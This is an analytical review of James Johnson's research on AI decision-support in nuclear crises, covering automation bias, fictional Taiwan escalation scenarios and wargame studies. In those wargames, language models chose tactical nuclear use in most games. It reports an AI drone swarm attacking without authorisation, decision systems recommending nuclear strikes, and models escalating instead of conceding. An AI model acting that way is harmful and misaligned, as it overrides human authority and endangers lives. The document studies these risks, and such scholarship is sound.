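Johnson had warned in 2020 that automation bias could lead people to treat an AI decision-support system's advice as the decision. In the 2022 article he adds that such a system selects what a commander sees. He cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who argues that this gives a machine power over people, because they don't know what it has left out. A machine could therefore become a strategic actor without anyone giving it that authority. Johnson called this "the AI commander problem" in a 2023 article of that title for the *Journal of Military Ethics*.

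Johnson also expects AI to disturb the chain of command. Western armies value "mission command", in which senior officers set the goal and junior officers work out how to reach it. A distant general with live information from every unit may be tempted to direct small actions personally, becoming what Johnson calls a "tactical general". Junior officers would then get less practice at making decisions and be less prepared to act alone when an enemy jammed their communications. They might also become less willing to question an order or a machine. To show why this matters, Johnson cites Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 rejected an automated warning of a missile attack. Sunlight reflected off clouds had triggered the warning.

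In a commentary for the European Leadership Network, a think tank, Johnson illustrates the problem with a fictional crisis in 2027. Xi Jinping orders an invasion of Taiwan, and Chinese fighters attack alongside a swarm of drones. Underwater drones warn the swarm that an American aircraft carrier is near. The swarm is low on power and out of contact with its controllers, so it decides on its own to attack, and Chinese drones disable the carrier.

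The Pentagon responds with a limited conventional strike on Yulin, a naval base on Hainan island that houses China's nuclear missile submarines. An AI "co-pilot" on the American bomber works from a list of approved targets and chooses the weapons and timing. Beijing thinks the Americans are trying to destroy its sea-based nuclear deterrent. It attacks American bases in Japan and Guam and sets off a nuclear weapon high above the Pacific near Hawaii. The pulse damages electronics but is not meant to harm the islands directly. Each side believes its actions are limited and will persuade the other to stop, but neither manages to convey this.

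The story illustrates inadvertent escalation well, but the AI commander problem less well. No officer gradually comes to depend on a machine's advice. The drones attack because someone sent them out able to fire without permission, which is pre-delegation, and a submarine captain who had lost radio contact could have started the same war. People in Washington then choose to bomb a base full of nuclear submarines, and people in Beijing choose to use a nuclear weapon. The AI mainly removes the point at which a Chinese officer might have decided not to attack the carrier.

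### Which of the limits still hold

Johnson restricted his 2022 argument to "narrow" AI, meaning systems built for particular tasks, such as facial recognition and Siri. He also cited DeepMind's StarCraft II player and DARPA's Alpha Dogfight project, in which software fought simulated air battles, as examples of programs that excel at narrow tasks and games. He described such algorithms as "static, pre-defined, and isolated", which is no longer true of the best AI. General-purpose models can now work on problems they have not met before, take in new information as they go and abandon a plan that is failing. The claim that machines can only extend old patterns is therefore much weaker now. Hunter and Bowen's version is weaker still, because they said that more data and computing power could not help.

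It doesn't follow that these models would command well in a war, where an enemy would try to deceive them. There is still almost no data from real nuclear crises to train them on, though human leaders have almost no experience of such crises either. At the end of the article, Johnson acknowledged that a future general AI could complete Boyd's whole loop without people and outwit any human opponent.

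His points about responsibility don't depend on how capable the machine is. He discusses a NATO project with Johns Hopkins University on a "digital triage assistant", which would help decide which of the wounded to treat first. If the software ranked a badly injured civilian below a soldier and the civilian died, who would be responsible? More accurate software might prevent some of these deaths, but it would still be unclear who was responsible for the others.

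The psychological problem could get worse as AI improves. Officers have good reason to trust a system that is nearly always right, so they may stop checking it and be unprepared when it fails. But trusting such a system would also prevent many human mistakes, and Johnson has no estimate of which effect would be larger. He proposes, among other remedies, that people oversee and approve the machine's decisions, but he says a hurried officer may approve whatever the machine suggests. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, also expects psychology and organisational behaviour to affect nuclear risk more than the technology does. He thinks confidence-building measures, which rivals used in the Cold War to avoid accidental conflict, could make military AI more likely to improve security than to harm it.

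### The stability-instability paradox

*Revisiting the 'stability–instability paradox' in AI-enabled warfare* (Johnson, 2024) examines the idea that nuclear weapons deter all-out war between two states but make smaller conflicts between them more likely. On the usual "red-line" reading, states feel free to fight small wars because they expect fear of nuclear war to keep them small. Johnson prefers the "brinkmanship" reading, in which states use the danger of losing control to win concessions, so every clash carries some nuclear risk. He doubts that better AI warning systems would help much, citing Robert Jervis's comparison with the game of chicken, in which better brakes would not make the game safer because the drivers would go faster to seem just as frightening. He then retells the 2027 crisis and the flash war, now both set in 2030. In the flash war, a Taiwanese patrol boat sinks a Chinese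 drone vessel at 6.30 in the morning. American and Chinese decision-support systems each treat the other side's precautions as a threat, and by 7.55 the American one is recommending a limited nuclear strike. Johnson says the stories are meant to illustrate and test assumptions, not to predict, and admits that fiction of this kind can't be falsified. He also says they support the brinkmanship reading, but they can't, because he chose how they end. His real case is the 1999 Kargil War, in which Pakistan sent troops and militants into Indian-held territory a year after both countries had tested nuclear weapons. India drove them back and the fighting stayed local, as the red-line reading would predict, though one war that stayed small does not show that the risk was negligible.

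## Generative AI, government advice and Harvard, 2025-2026

Since 2025 Johnson has written mainly about how generative AI might affect leaders in a nuclear crisis. He has kept his Aberdeen post and also has one at the Project on Managing the Atom, a research group on nuclear weapons and nuclear energy at Harvard's Belfer Center. His page on the center's website calls him both a visiting scholar and a research fellow. At Harvard he is writing *Machines at the Brink*, a book on how AI decision-support systems change deterrence, escalation and decisions in a crisis. The University of Aberdeen lists it as forthcoming. Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, funds his current project on the same subject.

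### Advising governments

Both institutions say Johnson advises the Pentagon, Britain's Ministry of Defence, NATO's Nuclear Planning Group and the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, which the Dutch government set up in 2023. The last role is the easiest to confirm. The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS), which ran the commission's secretariat, lists him in its *GC REAIM World Map* as a former expert, a separate group from the commissioners. But HCSS also says the commission finished its work in September 2025, so his biographies are out of date in describing that role as current.

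His Aberdeen page is more specific about the Pentagon, listing him as an outside expert for the Joint Staff's Strategic Multilayer Assessment programme. An earlier biography for The Conversation mentions the UK Office for Artificial Intelligence but not the Ministry of Defence. Public confirmation from NATO or the British government is hard to find, and the biographies give only the broad subjects of his advice.

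Johnson was a witness for the House of Lords committee that wrote *Proceed with Caution*, a 2023 report on AI in weapon systems. His publication list nevertheless includes the report, and Aberdeen's research archive cites it under his name alone. The committee took oral evidence from 35 people and received nearly 70 written submissions, according to *Proceed with caution* (2023), an article by Drone Wars UK, a campaign group that sent in one of the submissions.

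Johnson gave evidence remotely to a House of Lords committee on 15 June, together with Christopher King of the UN's disarmament office (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). He said AI would "inevitably diffuse within the nuclear domain". He suggested rules to require human supervision and settle who is responsible for errors. He also suggested the bans he already favoured on autonomous launch and on attacks against nuclear command systems. He doubted that the nuclear non-proliferation treaty offered a good model, because inspectors can monitor nuclear material, but AI is mostly software and private companies develop much of it.

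The committee also asked about an American bill to prohibit autonomous nuclear launch. Johnson set out both sides and found one objection persuasive, that Russia and China would have less reason to negotiate about their own automation if the United States ruled it out. Later events count against this, since China joined the United States in the 2024 agreement on human control even though the United States had already ruled out autonomous launch in its 2022 nuclear review.

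Johnson wrote a short policy note for the commission, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (2025). The British Foreign Office funded the series, and a disclaimer states that the notes don't represent the commission's views. Johnson retells his two Taiwan stories in the note, with changes. In the earlier version of the invasion, Chinese drones disabled an American aircraft carrier. In the new version, an American ship's AI mistakes a Chinese reconnaissance swarm for an attack and fires first. China's AI then recommends a limited nuclear demonstration, which goes ahead before the officers fully understand what is happening.

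The changes matter because the note's argument rests mostly on these stories. If the lesson stays the same whichever side fires first, and whether people or machines bring about the nuclear strike, then it doesn't depend on the plot. Johnson does cite a 2022 wargame at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, in which a war over Taiwan escalated without either side intending it. That is evidence that escalation can be inadvertent, but not evidence about AI.

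He recommends shared safety standards, arms control agreements that restrict fully autonomous systems in nuclear operations, joint wargames, and several human confirmations before any high-stakes military action. He doesn't explain in the note how rivals would check each other's software. Several confirmations would also add little protection if every officer relied on the same faulty forecast.

### Synthetic foresight

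Johnson turned to such forecasts in *GenAI and synthetic foresight at the brink*, published in the *European Journal of International Security* in May 2026. He distinguishes forecasting, which means using data to estimate how likely something is, from foresight, which means imagining several futures to prepare for surprises, without claiming that any of them will happen. Generative AI can combine the two by inventing a detailed story about what an enemy will do and attaching a percentage to it. Johnson uses the term "synthetic foresight" for this simulation of an adversary's intentions and of ways a crisis could escalate. The percentage makes the story look like a measurement, although there are no past nuclear wars to calculate it from.

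Some of the technology already exists. Johnson reports that the CIA has experimented with a chatbot that imitates world leaders, and that the French company Thales has built a system for military commanders that combines wargames with machine learning.

He thinks synthetic foresight could make a crisis more dangerous in three ways. First, rare disasters could come to seem normal. Intelligence analysts have often avoided predicting unlikely catastrophes because being wrong, as they nearly always would be, would hurt their reputations. Software doesn't have this constraint and can produce such scenarios continually. If a model keeps simulating a Chinese nuclear response to American naval movements, planners may start to treat that response as a standard possibility and write it into their plans.

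A generative system could also read ambiguous acts as hostile. In 2025 Iran answered American strikes by attacking a US base in Qatar in a way that avoided casualties, which human analysts understood as restraint. Johnson thinks a generative system might have labelled the attack simply as aggression. He doesn't test this, though it would be fairly easy to give a current model the reports available at the time and ask what Iran meant.

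Finally, each side's forecast could provoke the other side. A government that expects an attack raises its alert level. Its rival's software detects this and predicts an attack in turn, and the rival's response then seems to confirm the first forecast.

### The Taiwan crisis of 2028

Johnson illustrates the loop with a fictional crisis. An American carrier group approaches Taiwan after a series of Chinese drills. Starfire, an American decision-support system, reports an 82 per cent probability that China will fire missiles at Guam or Okinawa within 96 hours. An intelligence officer suggests that China may only be making a show of force, and a colleague points out that the system has been wrong before. The admiral in charge fears having to explain to Congress how he lost Guam. American forces raise their alert level, disperse aircraft that can carry nuclear weapons and bring in reinforcements.

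China's own system then puts the chance of an American strike within 48 hours at 91 per cent, and China mobilises its missile brigades. Starfire treats the mobilisation as confirmation and raises its estimate to 95 per cent.

A probability of 82 per cent means odds of about 4.6 to 1, and 95 per cent means 19 to 1. Starfire's increase from one to the other is justified only if China was about four times as likely to mobilise if it had been planning a strike as if it had not. But American forces were already visibly preparing for war, so a frightened China with no such plan would probably have mobilised too. The mobilisation is therefore weak evidence of what China originally intended, and the estimate of that intention should have stayed near 82 per cent.

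The chance of war may still have risen, because Chinese commanders now expected to be attacked. A single percentage doesn't show whether China had planned a strike all along or was reacting to the admiral. He would be right to prepare for a planned strike, but more preparation would make things worse if China was reacting to him.

Governments made this mistake long before AI, as Johnson's work on the security dilemma shows. He now claims that a precise number and vivid images of missiles in flight would make people less likely to listen to doubters. The story can't establish this, because readers can't tell whether the admiral trusted the system too much. It never reveals whether China meant to strike when Starfire first warned of it, or how many of Starfire's past warnings came true.

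In a second scenario, India's system misreads fuel convoys in Pakistan as preparation for nuclear signalling, although their timing fits an annual exercise. Yet Johnson also cites reports that analytic tools helped during a recent crisis between the two countries by clarifying activity at Pakistani bases that India might otherwise have misread. He would answer that those tools sorted data, whereas a generative system invents scenarios, but the real case still went better than the fictional one.

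Johnson wrote both scenarios with help from large language models, including ChatGPT, partly to see how they portray a crisis. He acknowledges criticism that such models tend to produce simple stories of escalation. The rise from 82 to 95 per cent may therefore reflect that tendency, or Johnson's own theory, as much as anything likely to happen near Taiwan. The scenarios make the three mechanisms easier to understand but don't test them.

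### Pauses, training and wargames

Johnson doubts that software could explain its reasoning well enough for leaders to follow it during a crisis, so most of his remedies concern people. He wants them to borrow "cognitive forcing" techniques from medicine and aviation, such as stopping to re-examine a diagnosis or working through a checklist before take-off. He also wants officers to learn about automation bias and practise questioning a machine's advice. He proposes wargames in which people and AI systems play together, so that researchers can see how one affects the other.

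The first remedy is in tension with Johnson's discussion, elsewhere in the article, of a 2024 Taiwan wargame at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. Leaders in the game slowed down to examine the reasoning behind an AI's recommendations, and Johnson treats the delay as a danger because commanders need speed. In the Carnegie article *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis*, Chivvis and Kavanagh (2024) also expected AI to affect the speed of decisions, leaders' perceptions and groupthink.

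Whether a pause helps probably depends on the time available. In the Taiwan story the warning covers 96 hours, which leaves plenty of time to ask whether China is reacting to American moves. A checklist for a missile attack would have to be very short. Johnson told the Lords that an American president might have about 30 minutes to respond to a Russian intercontinental missile, and as little as 15 if a submarine had fired it.

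### When the models play the leaders

The closest evidence on how language models handle a nuclear crisis comes from *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), a King's College London study in which three models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which didn't have to match the intention. The options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally a random accident replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one, and the opponent couldn't tell it was an accident.

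*King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (King's College London, 2026) leads with threats, which include alerts and posturing. It is more worrying that tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for battle, were also used in 95 per cent of games. The table gives each model's record separately.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached the level of strategic nuclear threats | Reached all-out nuclear war |
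|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Accidents caused both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars, after it had chosen extreme but lesser steps. Gemini chose all-out war once. None of the models picked any of the eight options for making concessions.

Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. It won none of the games without a deadline and 75 per cent of those with one. However, Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the difference.

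The results support Johnson's suspicion that language models lean towards escalation, at least in this game. But every game had a winner, in some scenarios a leader was told that the opportunity might not come again, and no human players faced the same choices. Payne describes the setting as deliberately artificial and says that nobody proposes letting these models make nuclear decisions. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* makes the related objection that AI does not have the role such studies give it. Johnson can accept this, since he is worried about advice, but the study then covers only half of his argument. It shows what the models would do, but includes no human leader who might accept or reject their suggestions.

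The models' predictions also fit his second mechanism poorly. If AI tends to interpret ambiguous acts as hostile, it should overestimate opponents' aggression. Gemini did, by an average of 55 points on a scale that reached 1,000 for all-out war, but Claude was almost unbiased and GPT-5.2 underestimated it by 43. Some of the worst mistakes came from complacency, which would have made a leader relying on the models' advice feel too safe. One turn from the deadline and close to winning, Claude mistook GPT-5.2's restraint for weakness and lost when GPT-5.2 escalated.

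### When people have the AI beside them

Christopher Whyte, who studies homeland security at Virginia Commonwealth University, ran two large crisis simulations with military and policy professionals, according to the university's Wilder School, where he teaches. Some participants had no AI, some used it as a decision-support tool, and some faced a situation in which AI had authority to make decisions itself. Participants hesitated, felt less certain and asked for more intelligence when AI was in charge, but behaved much as people do in a traditional crisis when it was only an aid.

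In another experiment, Whyte gave a case of foreign interference to almost 700 emergency and security professionals from the United States, Germany, Britain and Slovenia, according to the VCU Wilder School. Whyte (2025) found a similar reluctance to be assertive in a study of American national security decision-makers.

This is better evidence than fiction of how professionals react to AI, but it gives Johnson only limited support. His theory mostly concerns AI as an adviser, which is where Whyte found the least change. But people who behave normally may still judge advice badly. To test automation bias, an experimenter would have to give participants a confident but wrong forecast and see whether they acted on it. Whyte's participants in the interference case also didn't face a nuclear crisis.

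Johnson allows for both too much trust in AI and too much hesitation, which makes his theory hard to refute unless he can say when to expect each. He cites research that could help him do so. It found that people who know little about AI tend to distrust it, while those with moderate experience often rely on it too much. Researchers could test this by showing the same false warning to officers with different amounts of experience. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* recommends experimental wargames for a similar purpose and argues that the influence of AI on real decision-makers should be a top priority.

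### Could AI help leaders show restraint?

Marcus Holmes and Nicholas Wheeler, who study diplomacy, think AI could make a nuclear crisis safer. A frightened leader may see only one explanation for an enemy's actions. Software that feels no fear could suggest several and help the leader see the crisis from the enemy's side. Scimex's *Could AI help us navigate a nuclear missile crisis?*, a press summary of their paper, uses the Cuban Missile Crisis as its example and says that AI should complement human judgement and never replace it.

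Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* draws the opposite lesson from the Cuban missile crisis and two nuclear scares in 1983. It argues that an AI trained on the military doctrine of the time might have launched nuclear weapons, whereas people showed better judgment. But this argument assumes that the AI has authority to launch, which Holmes and Wheeler don't want either.

Johnson replies that under acute uncertainty, vivid simulations of disaster may narrow the choices leaders think they have. People would still be afraid when they read the machine's calm analysis. He adds that language models learn from writing about war that dwells on escalation, because historians find averted wars harder to document.

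RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* suggests a way of using AI that would meet part of this objection. Different models would examine escalation, military effects, the enemy's perceptions and ways to end the war, together mapping many possible paths without trying to predict which one will happen. Johnson warns that several systems may agree only because they share the same flaws. This is a good reason not to treat their agreement as confirmation, but it matters less if they are used to find options the staff had missed.

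Payne's games contain examples for both sides. In one, Claude identified that both countries might be mistaking defensive preparations for an attack, and it de-escalated. In another, it identified a dangerous spiral but still chose an expanded nuclear campaign, reasoning that backing down would invite more pressure. Understanding an opponent's fear can help a leader avoid war, but it doesn't make the leader want to avoid it. Johnson accepts that AI could support restraint under the right conditions, so his disagreement with Holmes and Wheeler is largely about how likely those conditions are in a real crisis.

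### Moral judgement and thinking styles

In *Can AI behave ethically during military crises?*, Johnson (2025) returns to the moral questions of *The AI Commander*. The article came out online in December 2025 and in *International Affairs* in January 2026. Johnson worries that officers who rely on AI advice will stop thinking of the moral decision as theirs. He proposes that designers combine firm rules, attention to consequences and the example of admirable people. For instance, a system might rule out certain attacks, then compare the likely harm from the remaining options and prompt the officer to consider what a commander of good character would do. He also wants a guaranteed way for people to override the system.

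A conference paper from June with the same main title, *Can AI behave ethically during military crises?* (2026), adds more practical measures, including a log of dissenting views and a record that investigators could audit later. It proposes measuring how often people override the system. That figure would be hard to interpret by itself, because officers might rarely override a system whose advice is good, or might have stopped checking. Investigators would also need to know how often officers overrode the system when it was wrong.

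In *Foxes And Hedgehogs In Human-Machine Nuclear Decision-Making*, Johnson (2026) argues that a leader's way of thinking matters as much as how the AI works. He distinguishes "foxes", who draw on many ideas and change their minds readily, from "hedgehogs", who rely on one big idea. He borrows the distinction from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who spent decades studying experts' predictions and found that foxes predicted better.

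Suppose Starfire gave its 82 per cent warning to both types. A fox would probably treat it as one estimate among several and look for evidence against it. A hedgehog who already expected China to attack might accept it at once, but one who was sure Beijing was bluffing might ignore it. Automation bias would then affect some leaders much more than others, and a government trying to predict its rival would have to understand the rival's leader as well as the software. But Tetlock's experts did not make their predictions while missiles might be on the way, and a fox with fifteen minutes to decide may think more like a hedgehog.
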